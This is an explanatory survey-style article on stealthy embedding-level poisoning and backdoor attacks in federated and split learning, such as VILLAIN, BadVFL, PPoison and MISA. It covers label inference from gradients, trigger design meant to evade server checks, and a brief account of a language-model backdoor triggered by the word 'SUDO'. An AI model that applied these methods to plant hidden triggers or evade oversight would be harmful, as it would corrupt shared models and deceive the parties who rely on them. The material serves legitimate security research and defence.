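# Stealthy representation-level attacks on federated and split learning

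## What participants exchange, and what the server can check

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that several parties hold and will not pool. Split learning does this by dividing a neural network, a model made of successive layers of arithmetic, into parts that run on different machines. The parties keep their raw data and send each other values computed from it. In split learning, these values are embeddings, the lists of numbers produced by the last layer on the sender's side. A representation-level attack alters embeddings, or how a participant computes them, without changing the raw inputs or the labels (the correct answers that the model is trained to predict). The attacker may want to plant a hidden rule in the model or only to make it perform worse. Checking the data or labels will not reveal the attack, and whether any other check can depends on who holds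 what during training.

### Who holds what

According to *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), Google proposed federated learning in 2016 to train a model across millions of phones. This original form is horizontal federated learning, in which clients hold different samples with the same features, like two hospitals that record the same measurements for different patients. Each client has its own labels and a copy of the whole model. It trains the copy on its own data and sends the server a model update, which is either the new parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) or the changes to them. The server averages the updates, usually giving more weight to clients with more data, and sends the average back for the next round. When training ends, each client has the full model and uses it independently.

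According to *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020), split learning addresses two problems with having each client run a whole network: it is too much for some devices, and it gives the server and every client full access to the model. In split learning, the client runs only the first layers, its bottom model, and sends the server the resulting embedding, which papers on split learning often call "smashed data". The server runs the remaining layers, the top model, and sends back a gradient, which lists how much the error would change with a small change in each number of the embedding.

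In vertical split learning, the clients hold different features of the same samples, and the server holds the labels. Each client has its own bottom model and no party has the complete model, so every prediction after training still needs an embedding from every client. A client that planted a backdoor during training can therefore trigger it itself at prediction time, whereas in horizontal federated learning the attacker has to get its trigger into an input that someone else feeds to their own copy of the model.

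Thapa and colleagues designed split federated learning because plain split learning serves only one client at a time. In their design, all clients run their bottom models in parallel and send embeddings and true labels to a main server, which returns gradients. Each client then updates its bottom model and sends the update to a second machine, the fed server, which averages the bottom models and returns the average to every client. Later security studies, including *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning* (2022) and *Analyzing the vulnerabilities in SplitFed Learning* (2023), examine this arrangement.

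In U-shaped split learning, the labels also stay with the client. The client keeps the first and last layers, and the server runs the middle ones. The client sends an embedding to the server, receives the server's output, finishes the prediction and computes the error. Gradients then travel the same route in reverse. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) includes a configuration without label sharing among its designs for hospitals, and Thapa and colleagues describe a variant of split federated learning with the same structure.

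| Protocol | Features | Labels | Model parts | What crosses the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal federated learning | Each client has all features of its own samples | Clients | Whole model on every client and on the server | Model updates up, averaged model down |
| Vertical split learning | Each client has some features of every sample | Server | One bottom model per client, top model on the server | Embeddings up, gradients down |
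| Split federated learning | Each client has all features of its own samples | Clients, who send them to the main server | Bottom models on clients, top model on the main server | Embeddings and labels up, gradients down; bottom-model updates to the fed server, averaged bottom model back |
| U-shaped split learning | Clients | Clients | First and last layers on the client, middle on the server | Embeddings up, server outputs down, gradients both ways |

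"Vertical federated learning" is the general term for joint training on different features of the same people or items, and papers disagree on whether split learning is a form of it. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *VILLAIN*, treat vertical split learning as one kind of vertical federated learning. *Decoupled Vertical Federated Learning for Practical Training on Vertically Partitioned Data* (2024) calls vertical split learning a "faithful implementation" of the idea for neural networks, and *BadVFL* (2023) takes a similar view. Liu and colleagues define the terms more precisely. They distinguish variants by whether the server-side part is trainable or a fixed formula for combining results, and they equate the trainable kind with vertical split learning.

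Dou, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *SecureSplit*, write instead that split learning "differs fundamentally" from both horizontal and vertical federated learning because it divides a single model between client and server. The trainable kind in Liu and colleagues' scheme also does this, so the disagreement seems to be about terminology. Usage of "split learning" varies too. Dou and colleagues reserve it for vertically divided data, while Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, also recognise a horizontal version. Here "vertical split learning" means any training in which clients hold different features of the same samples and send embeddings to a server that holds the labels and trains a top model, whatever name a paper uses for it.

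### One training step with a bank and an insurer

Bai and colleagues give the example of a national bank and an insurance company that have the same customers but different records about them. To extend their example, suppose a credit bureau runs the server and holds one label per customer, showing whether the customer repaid a loan or defaulted. In practice, the party with the labels may also contribute features. Before training, the parties have to match their records. They can use private set intersection, a cryptographic method for finding the customers they share without revealing the others. Each training step then runs as follows:

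1. The server names a batch of customers. The bank puts its features $x_1$ for each customer through its bottom model $f_1$ and gets the embedding $e_1 = f_1(x_1)$. The insurer computes $e_2 = f_2(x_2)$ from its own records. In general, client $k$ computes $e_k = f_k(x_k)$ and sends it.
2. The server joins the embeddings into one vector, $e = A(e_1, e_2)$. The usual choice for $A$ is to lay them end to end, so two embeddings of 64 numbers make a vector of 128. Averaging also works if the lengths match.
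3. The top model turns $e$ into a prediction. The server compares the prediction with the true label $y$ and computes the loss $L$, a number that grows with the error. It then adjusts the top model to lower the loss.
4. The server computes a gradient for each client, $g_k = \partial L / \partial e_k$, and sends it back. This has the same length as the embedding it answers.
5. Each client works out what $g_k$ implies for the parameters $\theta_k$ of its own bottom model. By the chain rule, $\partial L / \partial \theta_k$ is the sum over the batch of $g_k \cdot \partial e_k / \partial \theta_k$. The client moves $\theta_k$ a small distance against that gradient.

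Training continues batch by batch until the model stops improving. To predict for a new customer, the parties repeat the first two steps and the server runs the top model. The server may or may not tell the clients the result.

Nothing in this exchange verifies that $e_2$ is the correct embedding of $x_2$. The insurer could compute the correct embedding, add a fixed pattern of numbers and send the sum, and the server would carry out every later step as before.

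### Why the server cannot recompute an embedding

The server would need the insurer's features and the current parameters of the insurer's bottom model to recompute $e_2$, and the purpose of the protocol is to withhold both. A single audit of the bottom model would also help little, because the parameters change at every step. An honest client therefore sends a different embedding each time it processes the same customer, and the server has no fixed value to compare it with.

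The server can still run some checks on an embedding. It sets the embedding's length, so it can reject a vector of the wrong size, and it can look for numbers far outside the usual range. In vertical split learning, where it holds the labels, it can also compare a customer's embedding with those of other customers in the same class. But these checks only detect unusual embeddings. An unusual embedding may come from an unusual customer, and a careful attacker can stay within the normal spread. Shabbir and colleagues list the lack of robust ways to verify the integrity of training among the main limitations of split learning.

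What the server can check differs in other arrangements. In horizontal federated learning, a model update yields a complete model, which the server can run on its own test data if it has any and can read individual updates. In split federated learning, the main server has the embeddings and labels, the fed server has the bottom models, and neither has the raw inputs. Thapa and colleagues rest part of their privacy argument on keeping the two servers separate. In the U-shaped design, the labels never reach the server, so it cannot even make the comparison by class. Liu and colleagues describe a privacy option in which clients encrypt their embeddings and the server can only do arithmetic on the ciphertext. The server would then have to run any check on numbers it cannot read.

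### Where an attacker can act, and to what end

A malicious client can tamper with up to four things. It can change its inputs, as *BadVFL* does by putting patterns into local data before the bottom model runs. It can falsify its labels in horizontal federated learning, split federated learning and the U-shaped design, but not in vertical split learning, where it has none. It can send a false model update, which is the usual method in horizontal federated learning and is also possible in split federated learning through the fed server. It can also change the embedding in any protocol where embeddings cross the network.

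In *ProtoGuard-SL*, Shui, Jin and colleagues (2026) separate data-level attacks from representation-level ones and consider the latter stealthier. They are clearly stealthier against an inspector who can see the client's records. An auditor who checked the insurer's files would find every record in order, and would have to examine what the insurer sent to find the attack. The difference is smaller for the server, which never receives raw inputs and receives both kinds of attack as altered embeddings. In *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a survey of attacks on split learning, Khan and Michalas (2025) classify altered intermediate outputs as "model poisoning", along with parameter tampering, so the same attack can appear in the literature under two headings.

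One aim of an attack is to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model output a label of the attacker's choice whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, is present. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. In a representation-level attack, the trigger can be a pattern in the embedding with no counterpart in the raw data. The other aim is a general loss of accuracy on ordinary samples. Authors often call this "untargeted", but the term is ambiguous because Bai and colleagues also use it for a backdoor that produces any wrong label.

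Researchers evaluate backdoors with two measures. Main accuracy is the share of clean test samples that the model classifies correctly, and attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test samples that it assigns to the attacker's label. An attacker wants both to be high, but neither can be inferred from the other. Dou and colleagues trained an undefended model on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with one of four clients running VILLAIN, the embedding attack of Bai and colleagues. Main accuracy was 97% and ASR was 92%, so a server operator who tested the model only on clean digits would have had little reason to suspect an attack. Attacks on general accuracy have no trigger and therefore no ASR. Their damage is the fall in main accuracy compared with a model trained without the attacker.

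Papers define attack success rate (ASR) in slightly different ways. Dou and colleagues count triggered inputs "predicted as" the target label, while Shui and colleagues count those "misclassified" into it, which excludes samples that already belong to the target class. On a test set with ten equally common classes, a perfect model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% under the first definition, if it is applied to the whole set, and zero under the second. Differences of a few points between papers may therefore come only from the definitions.

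### An attacker without labels

Bai and colleagues set out a threat model, a statement of what the attacker has and can do, and Dou and colleagues build on it. In Bai and colleagues' model, the attacker is one client in vertical split learning. It has its own features, matched to the right customers, and receives its own gradients. It has no access to the top model or to other clients' bottom models, and it cannot change which customers are in a batch. It can choose which rounds and samples to poison, and it controls what it sends. Dou and colleagues allow several malicious clients and give the attacker a limited stock of labelled examples, but they assume that most of the training data are benign. Both papers assume an honest server. *Dullahan* (2024) addresses a malicious server in split learning without label sharing.

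Suppose the insurer wants every customer it marks with a trigger to be classified as "will repay". If it controlled the labels, it could mount a dirty-label attack by adding the trigger to the embeddings of some defaulters and relabeling them as repaid, so that the top model would learn to associate the trigger with repayment. This is impossible in vertical split learning because the server attaches the true label to whatever the insurer sends. The insurer has to use a clean-label attack, a poisoning attack in which every training sample keeps its true label.

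This restricts which samples are worth poisoning. Adding a trigger to defaulters' embeddings trains the top model to associate the trigger with default, the opposite of what the insurer wants. Adding it to customers at random doesn't help either, because the trigger is then statistically independent of the label and using it wouldn't reduce the top model's training loss. The trigger has to sit mainly on customers who repaid, and the insurer doesn't know who they are. It first needs label inference, which means working out which samples belong to a class without access to the labels. Bai and colleagues let their attacker start with one known sample of the target class. The attacker has to infer the others from the gradients, the only messages from the server during training that depend on the labels.

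## Backdoors planted by a client through its embeddings

Bai et al. (2023) designed VILLAIN for an attacker in this position. The client first infers which samples belong to its target class, then adds a trigger to the embeddings of some of them.

### Inferring labels from the size of a gradient

Suppose the insurer knows of one customer who repaid a loan, and call that customer's embedding $e_t$. To test another customer, $i$, the insurer has to meet the same record twice in training. The first time, it sends the honest embedding $e_i$ and keeps the gradient $g_i$ that the server returns. The next time, it sends $e_t$ instead and receives a different gradient, $\hat{g}_i$. It concludes that customer $i$ repaid if

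$$\frac{\|\hat{g}_i\|_2}{\|g_i\|_2} \le \theta \quad \text{and} \quad \|g_i\|_2 \le \mu,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_2$ is the length of a vector and $\theta$ and $\mu$ are thresholds that the attacker sets.

The test works because a bad prediction produces a large gradient. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, the gradient at the top model's output is the predicted probabilities minus the true answer (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). The server backpropagates this difference through the top model to get the gradient for each embedding.

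Suppose the model gives customer $i$, who did repay, a 90% probability of "repaid", so the difference is 0.1. After the swap, the bank's half of the joined vector still describes customer $i$ and the insurer's half describes another customer who repaid, so the probability might rise to 95% and the difference shrink to 0.05. Now suppose the model gives a defaulter a 90% probability of "default". After the swap, the insurer's half describes a customer who repaid, so the probability of "default" might fall to 40% and the difference grow from 0.1 to 0.6. If the top model's layers scale both gradients about equally, the ratio is 0.5 for the customer who repaid and 6 for the defaulter.

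The limit $\mu$ screens out customers whom the model already misclassifies. Their first gradient is long, which can make the ratio small regardless of their class. Bai and colleagues set $\mu$ from the average gradient length.

Each swap also carries a risk for the attacker, because the wrong embedding disturbs training and the server might detect the same vector turning up for many customers. Bai and colleagues therefore train a small classifier on the client to predict from an embedding whether the sample is in the target class. The client swaps only the most promising candidates, 14 in each batch of 128 on CIFAR-10 (a set of small photographs in ten classes), and uses the outcomes to improve the classifier. The client also draws the substitute at random from embeddings it has already assigned to the target class, so that no single vector keeps recurring. It makes no swaps in the first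 several epochs (passes through the training data), when the model is still unstable.

Bai and colleagues measure this stage by label inference accuracy, the share of samples assigned to the target class that belong to it. Target-class samples that the attacker misses don't lower this accuracy, which is reasonable for an attacker that only needs to poison a few samples. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy was 96.08%.

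They compared the swap with two methods from *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) by Fu, Zhang and colleagues. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe both methods in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. In the passive method, the client attaches a classifier to its bottom model and trains it on a few labelled examples. In the active method, the client also scales up its gradients during training so that the joint model relies more on the client's features. On CIFAR-10, the passive method reached 68.12% and the active one 76.35%. On MNIST, the advantage of swapping almost disappeared (94.03% against 93.70% for the active method).

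A third method, ExPLoit, reached only 18.96% on CIFAR-10, compared with 10% for picking samples at random. Its attacker builds a substitute for the top model, and Bai and colleagues suggest this approach fails when the attacker holds only some of the features.

### Adding the trigger

Once the insurer has a list of customers who probably repaid, it sends $\hat{e} = f(x) + E$ for some of them in place of the honest embedding $f(x)$. The trigger is

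$$E = M \otimes (\beta \cdot \Delta),$$

where $\otimes$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The mask $M$ has a 1 at each coordinate the attacker will change and a 0 everywhere else. The pattern $\Delta$ repeats the sequence $+\delta, +\delta, -\delta, -\delta$, where $\delta$ is the average standard deviation (the typical spread across samples) of the coordinates under the mask. The trigger magnitude $\beta$ scales the whole pattern.

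For an embedding of eight numbers with $\delta = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $M = [0,1,1,0,0,1,0,1]$, the trigger is $E = [0, +0.2, -0.2, 0, 0, +0.2, 0, -0.2]$. The insurer adds the same four small shifts to every embedding it poisons, and the other four numbers still describe the customer.

The mask covers the coordinates with the highest standard deviation. Bai and colleagues argue that a shift is harder for the server to detect in a number that already varies a lot. They also call these coordinates the most important in the embedding. This is plausible, since a coordinate with nearly the same value for every customer can't help the top model tell customers apart, but high variance alone doesn't prove that the top model uses a coordinate.

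With the default $\beta$ of 0.4, the trigger shifts each masked coordinate by 0.4 standard deviations, which is too little to stand out. The top model can still learn the trigger because it can combine many coordinates. Suppose 16 masked coordinates vary independently, each with standard deviation $\delta$. If the model adds the coordinates that have a plus sign in the pattern and subtracts those that have a minus sign, the trigger shifts the total by $16 \times 0.4\delta = 6.4\delta$. The total has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{16}\,\delta = 4\delta$, so the shift is 1.6 standard deviations. With 64 coordinates, it would be 3.2.

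Real coordinates are correlated, so these figures are only a guide. But a neural network layer can learn to compute such a weighted sum in training, while a server operator who checks one coordinate at a time sees only a shift of 0.4. In the experiments, the attack success rate was high on all six datasets only when the trigger covered at least 16 of the 64 coordinates, which is consistent with this explanation.

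Bai and colleagues add randomness so that the top model doesn't memorise one exact vector. For each poisoned embedding, the client turns a few of the mask's ones into zeros and multiplies the trigger by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.2. At prediction time, the client uses the full trigger without randomness.

Before the poisoning starts, the client also raises the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment) of its own bottom model, which gives its embedding more influence on the final prediction. It lowers the rate again for the attack. The server may prescribe a learning rate, but it cannot easily check that the client follows it.

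### What VILLAIN achieved with two participants

Bai and colleagues tested the attack on four image datasets and two financial ones. They split the features evenly between two participants, one of whom was malicious. They ran each experiment five times with a poisoning rate of 1%.

The poisoning rates are percentages of all the embeddings that the malicious client submits, whatever their class. The poisoned embeddings are all meant to come from the target class, which makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so a rate of 1% means that the client altered about 10% of the target class's embeddings.

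The table compares VILLAIN with a version that uses the same label inference but a simpler trigger. The client overwrites part of the embedding with the fixed pattern 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, without VILLAIN's randomisation.

| Dataset | ASR, VILLAIN | ASR, replacement trigger | Main accuracy, VILLAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00% | 96.53% | 96.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.68% | 23.66% | 76.87% |
| CINIC-10 | 99.55% | 64.56% | 62.78% |
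| ImageNette | 92.79% | 32.39% | 71.54% |
| Bank Marketing | 97.84% | 59.43% | 90.00% |
| Give-Me-Some-Credit | 100.00% | 92.27% | 78.37% |

VILLAIN's trigger contributes more to its success than its label inference does. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues tested the active label inference method of Fu and colleagues with two triggers, and the ASR was 14.45% with the replacement pattern and 84.96% with VILLAIN's additive trigger. Replacing the older label inference with VILLAIN's added about 14 points.

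The 75 points can't all be attributed to addition itself, because the two triggers also differ in size, position and use of randomisation, and the replacement pattern seems to cover only five coordinates. The comparison shows that a short fixed pattern is a weak trigger on harder datasets, but not that replacement is inherently weak.

Bai and colleagues say that the attack lowers main accuracy by less than 1%, though their CIFAR-10 results show a slightly larger drop, from 78.29% to 76.87%. In one series of ImageNette runs, accuracy was higher with the attack (70.54%) than without it (66.92%), so random variation between runs can be larger than the attack's effect. A server operator would struggle to notice the attack from main accuracy.

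The attack still worked when Bai and colleagues changed settings that the attacker doesn't control. With top models of three to seven layers, ASR on CIFAR-10 stayed between 96.83% and 98.68%. The way the server combines embeddings had a larger effect. ASR on CIFAR-10 was 94.85% when the server averaged them and 82.98% when it kept the smaller value at each position. On Bank Marketing, averaging lowered ASR to 70.68%. The backdoor also worked at a poisoning rate of 0.5%.

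Bai and colleagues went on to test VILLAIN against existing defences, and Dou and colleagues used it in their 2026 tests of newer ones.

### Control shrinks as participants join

An attacker who holds half of the features has a lot of influence over the prediction. Bai and colleagues reduced that influence by dividing the same features among more participants while keeping only one attacker.

| Dataset | 2 participants | 4 | 8 | 16 |
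|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.86% | 87.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.68% | 98.57% | 65.59% | 23.57% |
| CINIC-10 | 99.55% | 84.98% | 59.12% | 37.32% |
| ImageNette | 92.79% | 80.64% | 62.19% | 36.89% |
| Simulated financial data | 98.14% | 95.14% | 88.53% | 69.17% |

Bai and colleagues describe ASR as high for up to eight participants. This description is fair for MNIST and the simulated data but generous for the other three datasets, where ASR was already between 59% and 66%. They also gave the attacker the middle share of the features. The middle of a photograph usually contains more of the subject than the edge, so an attacker with a share from the edge might do less well.

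The decline has two possible causes. First, a client with fewer features makes more mistakes when it infers labels. On CIFAR-10, label inference accuracy fell from 96.08% with two participants to 65.39% with sixteen. Each mistake puts the trigger on a sample from another class and teaches the top model the wrong association. Second, the client's embedding is a smaller part of the top model's input.

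But mistakes can't explain most of the fall. With two participants, the passive method of Fu and colleagues was right only 68.12% of the time, yet its ASR with the additive trigger was still 78.99%. With sixteen participants, VILLAIN made mistakes at a similar rate, but its ASR was 23.57%. The loss of control over the joined embedding seems to account for most of the difference.

The protection this gives in practice depends on how many organisations take part. Bai and colleagues expect vertical split learning to involve a few large companies, and the *BadVFL* paper describes two-party training as the most common case. VILLAIN worked best under these conditions.

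### Replacing the whole embedding

The short replacement pattern in these comparisons was Bai and colleagues' own baseline. Some of the tests paired it with label inference from Fu and colleagues, whose paper is about stealing labels, so the name "Fu's trigger" would be misleading.

*Backdoor Attack Against Split Neural Network-Based Vertical Federated Learning* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2024) presents an attack based on replacing embeddings. It considers a common two-party arrangement in which one company has the labels but too few features and a partner supplies more. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the malicious partner starts with a small set of samples that it knows to be in the target class and computes their embeddings. It then runs mean-shift, an algorithm that repeatedly moves a point towards the average of its neighbours until it settles where the points are densest.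 The resulting vector is the trigger, which the partner injects during training. At prediction time, the partner sends the trigger in place of the real embedding of any sample it wants misclassified.

Unlike an arbitrary string of ones and minus ones, this trigger lies in the densest part of the target class. The top model is therefore already somewhat likely to assign it to that class before any poisoning, and a check for unusual values should not flag it. Its weakness is that every triggered sample has the same embedding, while two real customers would rarely have identical ones. VILLAIN avoids this by adding its trigger to the customer's own embedding, so each poisoned embedding is different.

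He and colleagues' attacker needs a small labelled set, while VILLAIN's attacker needs one labelled sample but has to tamper with training to find the others.

### Triggers in the client's data

*BadVFL*, by Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, appeared in April 2023, four months before Bai and colleagues presented VILLAIN at a conference. Each paper claims to be the first on its problem. BadVFL puts its trigger in the raw features, so it falls just outside the definition of a representation-level attack, and Shui and colleagues class it as data-level.

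The BadVFL attacker has a small labelled dataset, 40 images for CIFAR-10. It trains a classifier on their embeddings and uses the classifier to guess the labels of its training samples. It then picks a source class, whose images it wants the model to misclassify, and a target class. It copies source images and adds a small square of altered pixels, 3×3 or 5×5, where a change would affect the classifier's loss most. Finally, it slightly alters some real images from the target class so that their embeddings move close to those of the source images with the square.

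The server gives the altered images their true label, the target class, and the top model learns to associate this region of the embedding space with the target class. At prediction time, a source image with the square falls in the same region and gets the same label.

With two participants on CIFAR-10, BadVFL reached an ASR of 85%, and main accuracy fell from 81% to 77%. Its poisoning budget was 10% of the target class, while VILLAIN's was 1% of all embeddings. On a dataset with ten equal classes, these budgets alter about the same number of samples. When BadVFL altered a tenth as many samples (a 1% budget), its ASR was 61%. The papers also differed in their bottom models and choice of classes, so the gap between BadVFL's 85% and VILLAIN's 98.68% does not isolate the effect of using embedding triggers instead of input triggers.

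When the attacker put the square at a random spot, ASR dropped from 85% to 62%. The attacker also has to decide when to stop guessing labels and start poisoning. Out of 100 training rounds, switching after round 60 gave an ASR of 85%. Switching after round 10 gave 35% because the guesses were still poor, and switching after round 90 gave 37% because too little time was left to plant the backdoor.

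With more participants, BadVFL's results look better for the attacker than VILLAIN's. One attacker among ten still reached a 77.1% attack success rate on CIFAR-10, but it poisoned 20% of the target class and chose the two classes with the closest embeddings. Main accuracy also dropped from 84.1% to 77.5%, and a server operator who knew what accuracy to expect might notice that drop.

Bai and colleagues made a more direct comparison by adding input triggers to VILLAIN. A trigger of size 3 gave an ASR of 99.70% on CIFAR-10. ImageNette, which has larger images, needed a larger trigger, with an ASR of 41.69% at size 14 and 98.66% at size 42. An attacker can therefore succeed without an embedding trigger. An embedding trigger still keeps the records clean and makes the attacker's task simpler, because the client adds it after the bottom model has run, whereas an input trigger has to pass through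 a bottom model that changes throughout training.

Yu and colleagues, in *How to Backdoor Split Learning* (2023), combined an input trigger with a change to the bottom model. Shabbir and colleagues explain that the client inserts the trigger into some of its training data and trains an extra model to tell clean samples from triggered ones by their embeddings. The extra model pushes the bottom model to place triggered samples in a separate region, where the top model can easily learn to treat them differently. The attack is both input-level and representation-level, since the client alters its inputs and how it forms embeddings from them.

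### A trigger layer that the client can switch on

PPoison, which Liu, Lyu and colleagues published in *Future Generation Computer Systems* in 2026, replaces the fixed pattern with a small trainable layer. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the client attaches this layer to the output of its bottom model. When the layer is off, the client sends unaltered embeddings and the joint model predicts normally. When it is on, the layer converts the embedding of any input into one that the server's top model assigns to a chosen label. The client can't see the top model, so it trains the layer against its own stand-in classifier.

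VILLAIN adds nearly the same vector to every embedding. A trained layer can change each embedding differently, which should make it harder to find what the changes have in common. Using a trained layer also separates the attack from the bottom model, so an auditor who examined only the bottom model would find nothing wrong.

A survey about fine-tuning large language models (training them further on specialised text) describes PPoison but names no model or dataset used to test it. The survey reports no language-model results for any of the client-side backdoors it describes, including VILLAIN, which was tested only on images and tables. PPoison's inclusion in the survey therefore doesn't confirm that it was tested on a language model.

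The image results may not carry over unchanged to language models. A language model usually learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), so the labels are the client's own text shifted by one position. A client that has the text therefore has the labels too, and it can plant a backdoor without VILLAIN's label inference by writing a trigger phrase and the response it wants into its training text. The attacker's goal may also differ. VILLAIN's attacker wants one label out of two or ten, while an attacker on a text generator may want a particular passage or a general change in behaviour, for which a single embedding from a known "class" has no obvious equivalent.

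The closest experiment on a language model is in *Backdoor in the Middle*, a blog post by the company Gensyn. It used pipeline parallelism, in which several machines each run some of a model's layers. A participant running one of the middle stages planted a backdoor that produced misaligned output when the prompt contained the word "SUDO", without otherwise hurting performance. The experiment shows that a participant can plant a backdoor in a language model without seeing the whole model. However, it is weak evidence about a split-learning client that alters embeddings, because this participant received other machines' intermediate outputs, had no private data of its own to embed, and used a word in the prompt as the trigger.

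### Who can set off the backdoor

To use an embedding trigger, an attacker has to control an embedding at prediction time, as the insurer does. A loan applicant can influence the insurer's records but can't add 0.2 to the sixth number of a vector that the insurer's software computes. The insurer could use the trigger for applicants who pay it, but it would have to add the trigger to each applicant's embedding itself.

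An input trigger is less restrictive in principle, because anyone who can get the pattern into the client's data can activate the backdoor. BadVFL has this advantage only partly, because its attacker chooses the square's position separately for each image, using a classifier that an outsider wouldn't have.

The need for control creates other problems for the attacker. If the insurer leaves the partnership or another company takes over its role, the backdoor stays in the top model, but nobody can use it without knowing the trigger. If the server keeps its predictions private, the insurer can't confirm that the trigger worked. Each use also gives the server another chance to detect the attack, after training. *General test-time backdoor detection in split neural network-based vertical federated learning* (2025) addresses detection at this stage.

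A client that controls an embedding at prediction time may not need a backdoor, because it could send a misleading embedding to an unpoisoned model. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues study two such attacks, which they call replay and generation, in which a single malicious party steers the joint model towards the predictions it wants. They also add data poisoning to these attacks to test whether it can help when some parties matter more to the prediction than others. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a backdoor without a trigger for vertical federated learning.

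The benefit of poisoning is therefore the difference between the ASR on a poisoned model and the ASR the same altered embedding would have on a clean one. For VILLAIN, the runs with ExPLoit's label inference give a rough estimate of the clean-model ASR. In those runs the client used the same kind of additive trigger but put it mostly on samples from the wrong classes, and ASR was 16.93% on CIFAR-10 and 8.98% on CINIC-10, close to the 10% expected by chance. The small shift has little effect by itself, so nearly all of VILLAIN's success on these datasets comes from the poisoning. This may not hold for He and colleagues' trigger, which is a typical target-class embedding and might work on a clean model too.

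## Attacks where clients' models are also averaged

In split federated learning, a malicious client can attack through the embeddings and labels it sends to the main server, or through the bottom model it sends to the fed server for averaging. The client knows the labels of its own samples, so it can skip the label inference that VILLAIN depends on. The best-documented attacks in this setting try to lower accuracy rather than plant a backdoor.

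### How damage moves between the two halves

Wan, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *MISA*, write one round of training with $K$ clients as two updates:

$$w^T_{t+1} = w^T_t - \eta \cdot \mathrm{AGR}(g_1, \dots, g_K), \qquad w^B_{t+1} = \mathrm{AGR}(w^B_{t,1}, \dots, w^B_{t,K}).$$

Here $w^T$ and $w^B$ are the parameters of the top and bottom models, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g_k$ is the gradient for the top model that the main server computes from client $k$'s embeddings and labels. AGR is the aggregation rule, which a server uses to combine the clients' contributions. The simplest rule is an average.

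A false embedding enters through the first update, where it distorts $g_k$ and therefore the top model. The main server then uses that top model to compute the gradients it returns to every client, so the honest clients adjust their bottom models to suit it. After the fed server averages the bottom models, both halves of the model are damaged.

A false bottom model affects the top model through honest clients. Every honest client downloads the contaminated average and uses it to compute embeddings from clean data, and the main server trains the top model on those embeddings. An attacker in vertical split learning can't do this, because its bottom model never leaves its own machine. Filtering embeddings therefore can't be a complete defence here, and Xie, Huang and Lyu (2026) make this point in *TOFD* about the first stages of their own detector.

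### The claim of fivefold robustness

The earliest evidence on this arrangement comes from *Security Analysis of SplitFed Learning*, which reported in 2022 that a poisoning attack reduced accuracy only one-fifth as much in split federated learning as in ordinary (horizontal) federated learning. The paper attributed the difference to clients holding only the first layers, which leaves them fewer parameters to tamper with.

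The experiments used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The aggregation rule was either the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest, or the median, which keeps the middle value. This attacker knew the honest updates and the rule. Each malicious client took the average of the honest updates and shifted every parameter by a multiple of its standard deviation across clients, using the largest multiple that would get past the rule.

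The table shows the drop in accuracy in percentage points for ordinary federated learning and for three places to split the network. AlexNet and VGG11 are image classifiers, and FEMNIST is a dataset of handwritten characters grouped by writer.

| Dataset and model | Rule | Federated learning | Shallow split | Middle split | Deep split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Trimmed mean | 49.3 | 9.05 | 29.39 | 41.42 |
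| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | Median | 29.19 | 7.42 | 26.34 | 29.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Trimmed mean | 47 | 14.68 | 40.93 | 46 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | Median | 39.5 | 6.81 | 36.92 | 39.5 |
| FEMNIST, small custom model | Trimmed mean | 18 | 0 | 2.3 | 8 |
| FEMNIST, small custom model | Median | 8 | 0 | 1.6 | 5.2 |

The "five times" figure applies only to the shallow split. For AlexNet under the trimmed mean, the ratio is 5.4 at the shallow split, 1.7 at the middle one and 1.2 at the deep one. For VGG11, it falls from 3.2 at the shallow split to almost exactly 1 at the deep one. So on CIFAR-10, a client with most of the layers can do about as much harm as one with the whole model. Only FEMNIST shows a clear advantage at every depth.

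Raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 15% increased the damage by 11 points in federated learning and by 4 in split federated learning. But at 30%, AlexNet with the middle split fell to about 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

The paper recommends shallow splits, which also suit weak devices. But this advice is untested against malicious clients that alter their embeddings, because all the paper's attacks went through the fed server. The paper suggests perturbing embeddings as a next step.

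### MISA's two perturbations

Wan and colleagues took that step. Their attack, MISA, alters the embeddings and the bottom model in the same round.

For the embeddings, the malicious clients pool their samples of each class and compute the mean embedding $\bar{e}$ and the standard deviation $\delta$ of each coordinate. In place of an honest embedding $e$ from that class, they send

$$\hat{e} = \lambda e + (1-\lambda)\,\bar{e} - 1.5\,\delta, \qquad \lambda = 0.05.$$

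Suppose one coordinate has a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.4 among images of cats. A cat with an honest value of 2.6 gets $0.13 + 1.9 - 0.6 = 1.43$, and one with an honest value of 1.4 gets 1.37. Both results are about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean. The label "cat" doesn't change, so this half of MISA is a representation-level attack in the strict sense. The top model learns from the malicious clients that cats have low values in every coordinate, which is wrong for honest clients' cats.

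Wan and colleagues chose 1.5 to be large enough to do harm but small enough to escape detection. They keep 5% of the original embedding so that no two altered embeddings are identical. VILLAIN keeps the whole original embedding and adds its trigger to it.

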